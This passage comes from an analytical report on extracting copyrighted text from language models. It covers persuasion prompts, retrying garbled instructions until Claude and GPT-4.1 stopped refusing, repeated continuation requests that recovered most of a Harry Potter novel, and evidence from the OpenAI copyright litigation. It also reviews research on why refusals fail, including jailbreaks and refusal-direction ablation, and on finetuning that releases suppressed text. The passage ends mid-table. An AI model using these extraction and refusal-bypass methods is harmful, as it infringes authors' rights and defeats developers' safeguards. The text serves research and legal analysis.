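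Famous books are still a sensible choice for a first test of compliance, since a model can't reproduce text it has not memorised. But the study needed a separate check on memorisation, such as the public-domain books that Mueller and colleagues used as a control.

Both main models are now obsolete. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. OpenAI plans to end API access to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on January 14, 2027. Researchers have little time left to add the missing controls to the original experiment, and results from current models could differ because the training and safeguards have changed.

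### Larger samples with *Copyright Detective*

Zhang and colleagues published *Copyright Detective*, a system for collecting evidence of memorisation, in July 2026. The user supplies a reference text and chooses persuasion strategies. The system then runs the same sequence of rewriting, intent checking and repeated sampling, and plots the overlap scores. Two of the researchers, Zhaozhuo Xu and Denghui Zhang, also worked on the 2025 study, and the system uses that study's strategies and books, so the results are not an independent replication.

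In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to extract the opening 300 words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* without using persuasion, collecting 1,000 answers from each model.

| Model | ROUGE-L scores |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025 version) | From 0 to 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Median about 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Median about 0.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | No higher than about 0.1 |

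The answers from Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranged from a perfect match to no match. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two Llama models to larger models memorising more. This explanation fits other evidence about this novel, but ROUGE-L also depends on how often each model complied.

A sample audit report from the system shows similar variation. In 30 attempts to get a later version of Kimi K2 to continue *The Great Gatsby*, the average score was 0.43 and the highest was 1.0. The novel dates from 1925 and is out of copyright in the United States, so the example shows memorisation rather than a leak of text protected in that country. A language model wrote the narrative analysis in the report's appendix, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a person must check the analysis before anyone relies on it.

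GPT-4o mini's 1,000 low-scoring answers suggest that it rarely or never recites this passage when asked without persuasion. They don't support the paper's broader claim that the model is "genuinely safe". In the 2025 study, the same model had already responded to an emotional appeal with an answer that scored about 0.8 against the first 100 words of the same novel.

### The second cluster

Zhang and colleagues then tested persuasion on GPT-4o mini, asking for the first 100 words of *The Hobbit*. They collected 200 answers for each of three strategies: an emotional appeal, alliance building and reciprocity. Without persuasion, the scores clustered around 0.1. All three strategies raised the scores, and the emotional appeal produced a second cluster near 0.7.

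This is better evidence than the 2025 charts because it compares whole distributions rather than a mean with a median. The two separate clusters suggest that GPT-4o mini usually either declined or reproduced much of the passage. An average can mislead in this case because few answers might score near it.

The paper's main text calls the cluster of answers near 0.7 secondary, although the abstract's description of a shift from about 0.1 to 0.7 could suggest that most answers moved. The paper does not state how many answers were in that cluster. If it held 10% of the answers and the rest stayed at 0.1, the average would be only 0.16, but 20 independent attempts would still have an 88% chance of producing at least one answer in that cluster.

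It is also unclear how much of the passage a score of 0.7 represents. If the score is recall, the model reproduced about 70 of the 100 words in the right order. If it is precision, the answer might contain the whole passage or only one sentence with a brief comment. The system can calculate the longest unbroken match, but the paper does not report it for this experiment.

The paper also does not state how many different rewrites produced the 200 answers. If all 200 came from one wording, the result may not extend to other emotional appeals. The experiment again lacks neutral paraphrases, and its main comparison covers one book and one model. The first experiment used a different novel and a longer passage, so any difference in GPT-4o mini's results between the two experiments could come from the text rather than the persuasion.

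In an earlier version of the paper, from February 2026, Zhang and colleagues added foot-in-the-door to the strategies and took the best of up to 20 answers. The published version omits this comparison. The emotional appeal performed best, even with few attempts. In the 2025 study, foot-in-the-door had the strongest effect on the same model's typical answers about the same 100 words.

The rankings may disagree partly because of the scoring, since a strategy that occasionally produces an excellent match can rank high by its best answer but low by its median. But with only a few attempts, the best answer depends heavily on how the model usually responds, so differences in the prompts' wording are also a plausible cause. Testing many separately written versions of each strategy, with the same number of attempts for each, would show whether either ranking holds for other prompts.

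## How much protected text deployed models give up

The persuasion experiments on novels asked for a few hundred words at most, but commercial models can reproduce far more without any persuasion. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues recovered almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from one model and most of it from two others. An expert hired by OpenAI searched 20 million real ChatGPT conversations for articles by the news publishers suing the company and found only 24 verbatim copies, all probably short. These results can both be right because Ahmed and colleagues tested what a determined user can extract, while the search measured what ordinary users happen to receive.

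### A plain request, repeated

Ahmed and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 through their APIs. They split a short opening passage from each book, usually a sentence or two, gave the model the first part and told it to continue the text exactly. They went on only if the reply reproduced at least 60% of the withheld part in one unbroken run of words. They then repeatedly asked the model to continue until it refused, it announced the end of the book or they reached a fixed number of requests. They supplied no more of the book after the opening, so any further match had to come from the model's memory.

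Gemini and Grok continued the text immediately. Claude and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers sent them randomly garbled copies of the instruction, up to 10,000 per book, until one worked. The garbling added no argument for complying, so the study did not test persuasion.

The researchers tried thirteen books, eleven under US copyright and two in the public domain. They chose most of these because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily, so results for an average book would probably be much lower.

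### From most of a novel to none

The best-known results are for the first *Harry Potter* novel. Near-verbatim recall is the share of the book's words that the model reproduced in long, almost exact passages.

| Model | Garbled instructions needed | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
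| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1's 4.0% is about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter, because the model refused to continue past the chapter's end. Ahmed and colleagues then recovered more text with a more laborious method, restarting at each chapter by supplying its first sentence and retrying after refusals. The 4.0% therefore understates how much the model had memorised.

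In most pairings of a copyrighted book and a model, the model reproduced 10% or less of the book. Claude accounted for most of the exceptions. It reproduced at least 32% of three books and more than 94% of four others (the *Harry Potter* novel, *1984* and the two public-domain works, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*). No model reproduced more than the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel by Courtney Milan. Claude's longest passage from *A Game of Thrones* was 1,091 words, compared with 836 for Grok and 138 for Gemini.

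Part of the gap between *Harry Potter* and the other books may come from how the researchers tuned the procedure. For Gemini, they tried nine combinations of settings on *Harry Potter* and kept the one that extracted the most, which produced the 76.8% result. They used the same settings for the main results on every other book, but later found that these were not always the best choice for those books.

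Claude reproduced 97.5% of *The Great Gatsby* but also repeated long stretches of it. All four models added thousands of words that matched no passage in the book they were asked to continue. These additions often used the book's characters and plot.

### Comparisons, costs and disclosure

Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of how well the four companies protect books. They adjusted the procedure separately for each model to extract as much text as possible, garbled the instruction for only two of them, and mostly report the single run that recovered the most text. A fair ranking would need a much larger study that tested every model under the same conditions. The results do show that each of the four models had memorised long passages of at least one copyrighted novel and could output them.

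The cost varied about as much as the recall. Requests to continue often cost more than $100 per book on Claude and typically less than $1 on Gemini. The researchers concede, quoting earlier work on open-weight models, that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book". That is a fair point about piracy, although $2.44 for three quarters of a novel is less than most paperbacks cost. The availability of easier methods doesn't affect whether the model memorised the book.

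The researchers told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about the results on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days before publishing. The first three acknowledged the notice. By November 29, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface. On December 9, when the waiting period ended, the procedure still worked on some systems. The companies have since released newer models, to which these percentages may not apply.

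### What experts found in the cases against OpenAI

In the consolidated copyright cases against OpenAI in New York, both sides hired experts to measure regurgitation. The news publishers suing include *The New York Times*, the *Daily News*, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and Ziff Davis. Thirteen authors, the Authors Guild and related companies form a separate group of plaintiffs. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September as part of a request for judgment without a trial, summarises the studies of news articles. A companion brief (OpenAI, 2026) summarises the studies of books. The figures below, including those from the plaintiffs' experts, are as OpenAI presents them.

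| Expert hired by | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 million ChatGPT conversations, searched for news articles | 24 verbatim cases (0.00012%) |
| *Times* and *Daily News* | ChatGPT conversations, searched for news articles | 0.00011% |
| OpenAI | Over 68,000 outputs from prompts about 710 random articles | No cases |
| OpenAI | Over 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 random articles | On average, 2.3% of an article |
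| *Times*, *Daily News* and Ziff Davis | Over 250 million prompts designed to force regurgitation | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of articles; on average, under 4.4% of each of those |
| OpenAI | The same 20 million conversations, searched for 212 books | 14 cases |
| Authors | 108 million conversations, searched for books | 31 cases |
| Authors | Over 5.3 million prompts, nearly all containing passages from the books | Longest passage 1,899 words |

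The passages in real conversations were short. The longest verbatim news passages that OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words. Of the 14 book passages, 12 had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. Ahmed and colleagues discard any match of fewer than 100 words, so their measure would have counted at most one of the 14. The searches of real conversations counted much shorter matches and still found very little.

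Finding zero leaks in 68,000 outputs is weaker evidence than the number of outputs suggests, because they concerned only 710 articles and repeated prompts about one article reveal little about the others. If none of 710 randomly chosen articles leaks, up to about 0.4% of all the articles could still leak under the same prompts (at the 95% confidence level). *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) puts the number of works in dispute at 10.8 million, and 0.4% of that is more than 40,000 articles.

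A random sample may also include articles that the models never saw. According to the trade site PPC Land, OpenAI argues that the publishers' own experts trace only 6.3 million of the articles to its training data. If so, the models could not have memorised about 42% of a random sample, or around eight of the 19 articles in the adversarial test. If they reproduced nothing from those eight, the average for the other eleven would be about 4% rather than 2.3%. An average over so few articles can also hide an extreme case. The 19-article average would still be 2.3% if the models reproduced 44% of one article and nothing from the rest.

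The brief calls the prompts in that test "adversarial" without describing them, so it is unclear whether any used persuasion. It stresses that no ordinary user would think of such techniques. That is a reasonable objection to treating the 2.3% figure as typical, but the test was meant to find worse behaviour than ordinary use would produce.

The publishers' 250 million prompts used non-public models and settings that ChatGPT users can't change. Multiplying the two upper limits, 2.6% and 4.4%, gives at most 0.11% of the text of an average article, about a twentieth of what OpenAI's expert extracted. One likely reason is that OpenAI's expert sent more prompts per article, about 500 for each of the 19. The *Times* alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles, according to PPC Land, so if the publishers' experts tried every article, they sent at most about 40 prompts for each. The two sides may also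 have counted matches differently.

If the true share is close to 2.6%, the publishers' experts got part of the text of more than 150,000 articles. On average, they got little of each, about 44 words or fewer from a 1,000-word article.

The 1,899-word passage came from *A Game of Thrones*. It is only 0.62% of the novel, but it is longer than any passage Ahmed and colleagues extracted from it. An older OpenAI model produced the passage, whereas Ahmed and colleagues got no countable passage from the novel using GPT-4.1. The authors' expert sent millions of prompts and supplied passages from the books, while Ahmed and colleagues used a single opening in their main test. Greater effort can therefore reveal text that a simpler procedure misses.

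### The dispute over the logs

In July 2026, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations. They also asked it to find that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation, or would have shown it if OpenAI had produced them properly.

They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued in December 2023, and kept deleting them after a May 2025 court order to preserve them. They say it also compressed tens of billions of others, making them unsearchable, and destroyed nearly all its API logs. The last claim matters because a search of consumer chats would miss anyone who extracted text through the API, as Ahmed and colleagues did.

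The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations, but accepted a sample of 20 million after OpenAI objected to the cost. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI then replaced 10% of the chosen conversations, some because it had deleted them and others because of a processing error. It first delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, which led Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to call the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions in January 2026, a week before fact-finding ended, but the publishers say that it still concealed some of their names and web domains, which hampered their searches.

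The News Plaintiffs' most serious accusation is that OpenAI misled the court about what it could search. OpenAI had said that finding the publishers' articles in its logs would require a new and expensive system. The plaintiffs say an OpenAI witness later revealed that, by June 2023, the company had assembled 78 million searchable conversations with identifying details removed. They also say that OpenAI had run internal tests for regurgitation, although many of the details are redacted in the public version of their motion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the lead lawyer for the *Times* as saying that OpenAI "lied" to the newspapers, the public and the court.

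OpenAI denies wrongdoing and has accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It argues that the publishers have mischaracterised events and built their motion on routine practices in heavily litigated cases, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). OpenAI had earlier told the court that the 78 million conversations came from the same body of data as the sample and would add nothing new.

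Some of the logs also date from before OpenAI installed a filter against regurgitation. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Judge Wang ordered the company to hand over 88 million of these earlier logs, apparently the 78 million and another 10 million. Later logs include only the copied passages that got past the filter, so if it blocked many, the earlier logs should contain more.

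The authors' search provides a rough check on this. Their expert searched 108 million conversations, the sum of the 20 million and the 88 million, so the search probably included the earlier logs. It found 31 cases. Even if all 31 came from the 88 million, the rate would be only 0.000035%, half the 0.00007% that OpenAI's expert found in the later sample. The experts may have used different rules for what counts as a match, and the search covered books rather than news. Still, if it did include the earlier logs, the logs from before the filter do not seem to contain a large amount of copying from books.

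If the original sample had contained ten times as many copied articles as OpenAI's expert found, or 240, the two million replaced conversations would have had to contain about 216 of them, which is 90 times the rate in the rest. That seems unlikely if OpenAI lost those conversations for technical reasons unrelated to their content.

Deletions made before the sample was drawn are harder to assess. The publishers say that the lost material includes chats that users deleted or held in a temporary mode. People may use those options more often for things they don't want on record, such as getting around a paywall, but nobody can now check. The two sides' experts reached nearly the same figures, 0.00012% and 0.00011%, which suggests that they searched competently. But if the available conversations are unrepresentative, both figures will be wrong in the same direction.

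Neither side has changed its position. OpenAI repeated its figure of 24 cases in a brief of October 23, 2026 (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). The same day, the publishers filed a 76-page brief opposing OpenAI's and Microsoft's requests for summary judgment (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). Rijo reported on November 2 that the court had not yet ruled on the requests.

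### Ordinary-use rates and worst-case rates

The figures in OpenAI's briefs would not contradict the extraction of whole books, even if all of them were accurate and the court accepted the sample, because the studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Ahmed and colleagues | Expert searches of ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Mostly books that another model had memorised heavily | Millions of articles, and 212 books |
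| Prompts | A book's opening, then repeated requests to continue | Whatever users typed |
| Models | Four models from four companies, in 2025 | Earlier OpenAI models |
| Denominator | Words in the book | All conversations |

The lawsuit covers seven OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, while Ahmed and colleagues tested four other models. That difference alone would make a direct comparison unreliable. Their 95.8% result came from an Anthropic model and can't be used to estimate what ChatGPT would have given its users.

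The denominator accounts for much of the apparent conflict. An *ordinary-use rate* is the share of all conversations in which the user receives protected text. If nearly all such cases come from users who want the text, then

ordinary-use rate ≈ share of conversations that seek the text × share of those that succeed

The ordinary-use rate is low partly because people use ChatGPT for so many other things. If one conversation in 100,000 seeks a publisher's text and 12% of those succeed, the rate is 0.00012%. The rate is the same if one in 10,000 seeks the text and 1.2% of those succeed. A model could recite a whole novel to everyone who asked and still have a tiny ordinary-use rate if hardly anyone asked.

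When it earlier objected to handing over the sample, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations were unrelated to their claims about outputs, which leaves fewer than 2,000 that might be related. If the 24 verbatim cases are among them, the rate within this group is at least 1.2%, about 10,000 times the rate among all conversations. OpenAI made the statement before it delivered the sample, and "related" could mean several things, so the 1.2% only illustrates how much the rate depends on the choice of denominator.

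OpenAI calculated its rate of 0.00007% for books by dividing the 14 cases by the 20 million conversations. Those conversations contain 95 million outputs, and dividing by outputs instead would give about 0.000015%. Neither rate is wrong, but a rate per conversation can't be compared with one per output, let alone with the share of a book that one determined user recovered.

A tiny rate can also produce many cases. At 0.00012%, a billion conversations would contain

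1,000,000,000 × 0.0000012 = 1,200 cases

The estimate rests on only 24 cases, so even if the sample is representative, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 800 to 1,800. If the passages in the sample are typical, most of these would be copied sentences rather than whole articles.

A *worst-case rate* is the share of a work, or of a set of works, that someone can obtain with the most effective method available. Researchers can establish only a lower limit, since a better method may always recover more, as the chapter-by-chapter test of GPT-4.1 did. Retraining a model on new examples, which neither body of evidence includes, can release more still. Worst-case results also depend heavily on which works the researchers choose. Ahmed and colleagues looked for books a model was likely to have memorised, which is better for finding out whether extensive copying is possible. OpenAI's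 expert drew articles at random, which is better for estimating how common such copying is.

Persuasion could make the worst case much worse while barely changing the rate in ordinary use. If persuasive wording made everyone who sought a publisher's text twice as likely to succeed, the 24 cases in the sample would become 48, and the rate would still be only 0.00024%. The experts would hardly notice the change in their searches.

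## Why refusals give way while the text stays in the model

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why models grant requests they were trained to refuse. More than one may be right, but they lead to different predictions. If models have learned to defer to experts, a false claim of expertise should work and random typing errors should not. If refusal training covered too few kinds of wording, both should work. All of the explanations are consistent with refusal training leaving the text in the model, and experiments with retrained models indicate that long passages of copyrighted books remain in the weights after a model has stopped producing them.

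### Helpfulness against refusal

Wei and colleagues' *Jailbroken* (2023) traced failed refusals to two weaknesses in training. The first is that developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a user can word a request so that these goals conflict. Some jailbreaks add a harmless-looking instruction about how the answer should begin or which phrases it should avoid. Training has penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions, so it tends to follow this one, which makes a refusal harder to write.

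Many persuasive requests fit the same description. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who cites an educational or research purpose, which strengthens the case for helping. If this account is right, a reason to help should work better than neutral text of the same length. The account is hard to test without looking inside the model, because one can say afterwards that almost any successful prompt strengthened one goal or weakened another. Research on models' internal workings offers more direct support. According to *SpecCloak* (2026), Deng and colleagues found that attention heads (components that pass information between words) involved in continuing a text compete with heads involved in safety.

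### Wording that refusal training did not cover

Wei and colleagues called the other weakness *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers an enormous variety of writing, while refusal training uses far fewer examples, so a model may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse.

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers used a standard instruction to turn 1,200 harmful requests into verse. The requests succeeded more often as verse in every model family, with increases ranging from a few percentage points to more than 60, depending on the company. Verse adds no argument for complying, so the result suggests that changing a request's form can be enough to overcome a refusal. However, some of the increase may come from rewrites that softened the request.

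In tests on *SORRY-Bench* requests, misspellings and slang changed compliance far less than persuasion did, and misspellings made some models refuse slightly more often. Mismatched generalisation is compatible with either a large or a small effect, because it doesn't specify in advance which forms the training missed. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* derives a more specific prediction from it and reports supporting evidence: techniques that a model resists separately should succeed in combination. But several weak influences could also add up to a successful jailbreak without any gap in the training.

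If this explanation is right, persuasion works only because a courteous message from a supposed colleague doesn't resemble the mostly blunt examples used in refusal training. Refusal training probably covers less common languages least, so persuasion should succeed more often in them. But *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found that it succeeded more often in English and Hindi than in Indian languages that the models handled less fluently. A model may have to understand an argument to be swayed by it, which would explain the result. But a model may also comply in a language it writes badly and produce nothing useful, and the researchers attribute many of the low success rates to limited proficiency.

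### The first words of an answer

A model writes one token at a time, and each token affects the next. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They compared models before and after the training using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another:

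D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

Here P(x) is the trained model's probability for a possible next token x, Q(x) is the untrained model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose an answer can open with only two words, one refusing and one agreeing. If the trained model refuses 90% of the time and the untrained model 10%, the divergence is 1.76. If a later choice between two words is 55% to 45% in one model and 50% to 50% in the other, the divergence is 0.005. Qi and colleagues found that most of the divergence came at the start of the answer. When they made simple refusal openings more likely in models without safety training, those models became about as safe as trained ones.

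*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) offers three reasons why safety training mainly changes the opening of a reply. People usually refuse at the start of a reply, so the training examples do too. The training also penalises large departures from the earlier model, which favours changing as few tokens as possible. Finally, changing the opening is an efficient way to change the rest, since later words depend on earlier ones.

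This could explain why repeated attempts work. If a model usually opens with a refusal but occasionally opens by agreeing, a user who keeps trying will eventually get the agreeable opening and whatever follows it. Persuasion would help by making that opening more likely, but other methods could do the same. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse less when they must answer a question about hazardous knowledge with a single letter, a format that involves no persuasion but leaves no room for the usual opening.

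The first words of an answer only partly explain why refusals give way. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signs of harm grow stronger as a harmful answer gets longer. If researchers interrupt the answer partway through with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, the model often refuses to go on. The model therefore still has the information it needs to refuse after the opening, but it doesn't ordinarily act on it.

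Developers can also move the point at which a model decides whether to refuse. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess the conversation before deciding how to answer. The effect of the training then spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision, so it does not have to be concentrated in the opening words. Overwriting the decision still made the reply safer or less safe, depending on how the decision was changed.

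### Refusal as a signal inside the model

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern in these numbers that controls refusal. They averaged the activations for two sets of requests and took the difference:

r = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

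Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to answer them when a single pattern was removed from their activations. Adding the pattern made the models refuse harmless requests. Ordinary users can't edit activations, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts also weaken the pattern.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that families of patterns, rather than a single pattern, control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions in every model they tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found a different pattern for each, though the patterns shared a core. Much of this research uses harmful requests, so applying it to copyright refusals means assuming that they depend on the same core.

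In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models have one internal signal for harmfulness and another for refusal. Strengthening the harmfulness signal made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal signal made them refuse without changing that judgment. Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. The researchers built a detector from the harmfulness signal, and their conference slides describe it as especially good at catching persuasive jailbreaks, compared with a separate model trained for the task. Persuasion may therefore often act after the model has registered that a request is harmful, by weakening the link between the harmfulness signal and refusal.

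By contrast, the earlier paper *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal itself in most models, strongly in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B. But the researchers checked this signal by showing that adding it caused refusals, so they may have partly measured refusal. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal patterns are clearly separate only in certain layers, so the result can also depend on which layers researchers examine.

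All of this work describes where a refusal fails inside the model, but it doesn't explain why a particular sentence causes the failure. Either persuasion or meaningless text could weaken the signal.

### Patterns learned from people

Meincke and colleagues write that they don't know exactly why persuasion works on language models. They find it most plausible that models learn the patterns from training text, in which people constantly defer to experts, return favours and keep to their commitments. Human raters then reward polite, cooperative answers, which may reinforce these patterns. If this explanation is right, persuasion in particular should have an effect, and a respected source should be more effective than an unreliable one.

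A study of five families of open models tested the idea on multiple-choice questions. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of the models, from base models to finished chatbots. In the main test, the prompt contained someone's claim that a wrong answer was right. The researchers measured how far the model's own answer was ahead of the suggested one:

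lead = ln P(own answer) − ln P(suggested answer)

The claim reduces the lead by an amount called the *push*. A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Every base model gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. The researchers ran ten such comparisons on four sets of questions for each finished model, and the direction matched the base model's in 196 of 200 cases. Deference to sources therefore seems to come from pretraining. Much of the effect was not deference, though, since mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim.

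Giving in to an objection comes instead mainly from post-training. When the user expressed doubt without giving a reason, base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did. The finished models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly. Yao and colleagues' results thus support both parts of Meincke and colleagues' account, but each for a different behaviour.

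The study measured single-letter answers, mostly from small models, and did not measure refusals. Still, the distinction between a lead and a push may help explain why persuasion looks powerful in some experiments and weak in others. The overall odds ratio of 1.9 in the 2026 Wharton study corresponds to a push of ln 1.9, or about 0.64. A push of that size raises a compliance rate of 35% to about 51%, but a rate of 0.1% only to 0.19%. If persuasion shifts the log-odds of compliance by a similar amount for every request, it will raise compliance substantially on borderline requests but very little on requests the model almost always refuses.

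Two other experiments tested the effect of the supposed source of a request or claim. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Prompts Disguised as Scientific Language* (2025) describes an attempt to elicit biased statements with summaries of scientific papers. Removing the authors' names and the place of publication made the summaries less effective on GPT-4o. The rest of the wording stayed the same, so unfamiliar language does not easily explain the result. Scientific style itself seemed to make the summaries less persuasive.

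The 2024 paper *Who's asking?* found that models' willingness to give harmful information depended heavily on what kind of person they took the user to be. Models interpreted dangerous questions more charitably for some kinds of user. This can be reasonable, since a question about lethal doses means something different coming from a pharmacist. But a chatbot usually can't check who is asking, so a false claim about identity can have the same effect as a true one.

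Post-training also seems able to reduce deference. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) reports that susceptibility to signs of prestige ranged from 17.4% for GPT-5.4 to 49.2% for Llama 3.1, and suggests that more extensive post-training explains the leading models' lower rates. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that higher-status persuaders did better with every model in simulated conversations, but that their advantage was smaller with larger models. Neither study tested refusals.

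### Random changes as a test case

Random changes to a prompt contain no argument, expert or favour. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) describes tests in which researchers inserted strings of random characters into harmful requests, or edited and deleted characters at random positions. These changes weakened the refusals of models at the time. Ahmed and colleagues later used garbled instructions to get past refusals on copyrighted books. Here is what each explanation would predict for persuasion and for random changes:

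| Explanation | Persuasion | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness competes with refusal | Works if it adds a reason to help | Little effect |
| Refusal training covers too few kinds of wording | Works if the training examples are mostly blunt | Work if garbled requests are rare in the training |
| Refusal depends on the first words | Works if it makes an agreeable opening likelier | Work if they occasionally change the opening |
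| A small internal signal carries refusal | Works if it weakens the signal | Work if they weaken the signal |
| Models learned human patterns of deference | Works, and more so with a credible source | Little effect |

Random changes to a prompt can make refusals fail without persuasion, so learned deference and competing goals can't be the only causes. Persuasion may still work differently from random changes, which usually need many attempts, some of which might have succeeded with the original wording. Misspellings had only a weak effect in the *SORRY-Bench* tests, which also suggests that persuasion has an effect beyond that of random changes.

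A combination of causes best fits the evidence. Refusal seems to be a shallow learned behaviour that many kinds of input can disrupt, which explains why noise and verse can work. Patterns learned from human writing then help determine which ordinary sentences disrupt it most. This would also explain why, in the Wharton study's matched prompts, changing only the person who asks made a difference.

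### Retraining brings the text back

A model that refuses to output a passage may still store it. *Suppressing* memorised text means making the model unlikely to output it, while *removing* it means changing the weights so that no practical method can recover it. If a method extracts the text without supplying it, the text was only suppressed. Failed attempts don't prove removal, because a better method may succeed. Unlearning aims to remove text, but it has its own problems.

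*Who's asking?* provides some evidence that models suppress restricted text, reporting that harmful content can persist in a model's internal activity even when its answer is safe. The evidence for copyrighted text is much stronger, and comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested 81 books by 47 authors in March 2026. They used *finetuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, to teach GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn a description of a scene into prose, as a story-writing tool might. They then gave each model descriptions of scenes from books not included in the finetuning examples.

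Before finetuning, GPT-4o reproduced very little. Its average bmc@5, the share of a book's words that appear in copied runs of at least five words, was 7.36%, and no copied run was longer than 26 words. After finetuning, it reproduced far more of some books. The table gives its results after finetuning on novels by Haruki Murakami, who wrote none of the books listed.

| Book | bmc@5 before | bmc@5 after | Longest run in one output, after |
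|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 394 words |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 467 words |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 425 words |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 10.8% | 69.2% | 444 words |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 15 words |

The highest scores, around 85% to 90%, are strong evidence of memorisation. For *Coraline*, runs of at least 50 words cover 68.9% of the book. The score for *Human Acts* is much weaker evidence, since the chance level was about 11% and no run exceeded 15 words. Books by authors other than Murakami averaged 48.5% across all three models. Popular books scored higher, with a rank correlation of about 0.70 between a book's average score and its number of Goodreads ratings.

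### Where the recovered text came from

Finetuning could have taught the models the text that they later produced, so Liu and colleagues varied the examples. In one set of tests, they finetuned on other books by the author being tested. In another, they finetuned only on Murakami and tested 51 books by 32 other authors. Extraction was no weaker in the second set, so the models had not merely learned to imitate the right author. The choice of Murakami hardly mattered either, since repeating the test with five randomly chosen pairs of authors produced scores that almost matched those from the Murakami models (a correlation of 0.98).

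Finetuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels led the model to reproduce about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as finetuning on Murakami did. Finetuning on the same number of machine-written stories, in the same format, raised the score only slightly and produced almost no long copied runs, so the writing task alone is not enough to make the model release the text.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the examples need to overlap with what the model saw in pretraining, as Woolf's novels almost certainly do. That is plausible but unproven, because the machine-written stories also differ from Woolf in style and may have trained the models to write prose unlike Margaret Atwood's. Training the models on newly written literary fiction would separate the two explanations. The researchers also used only one book to compare Woolf with the machine-written stories.

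The copied text could also have come from the prompt, because a detailed description of a scene may contain phrases from the book. The scoring excludes such phrases, and Liu and colleagues also checked whether descriptions closer to the original wording led to longer copied runs. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, all the correlations were below 0.1. In addition, 39.9% of GPT-4o's copied runs of more than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one described, so the prompt could not have supplied them.

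The clearest test used Llama 3.1 405B because Meta released both the base model and the post-trained version, so researchers could measure the same books at three stages.

| Stage | bmc@5 |
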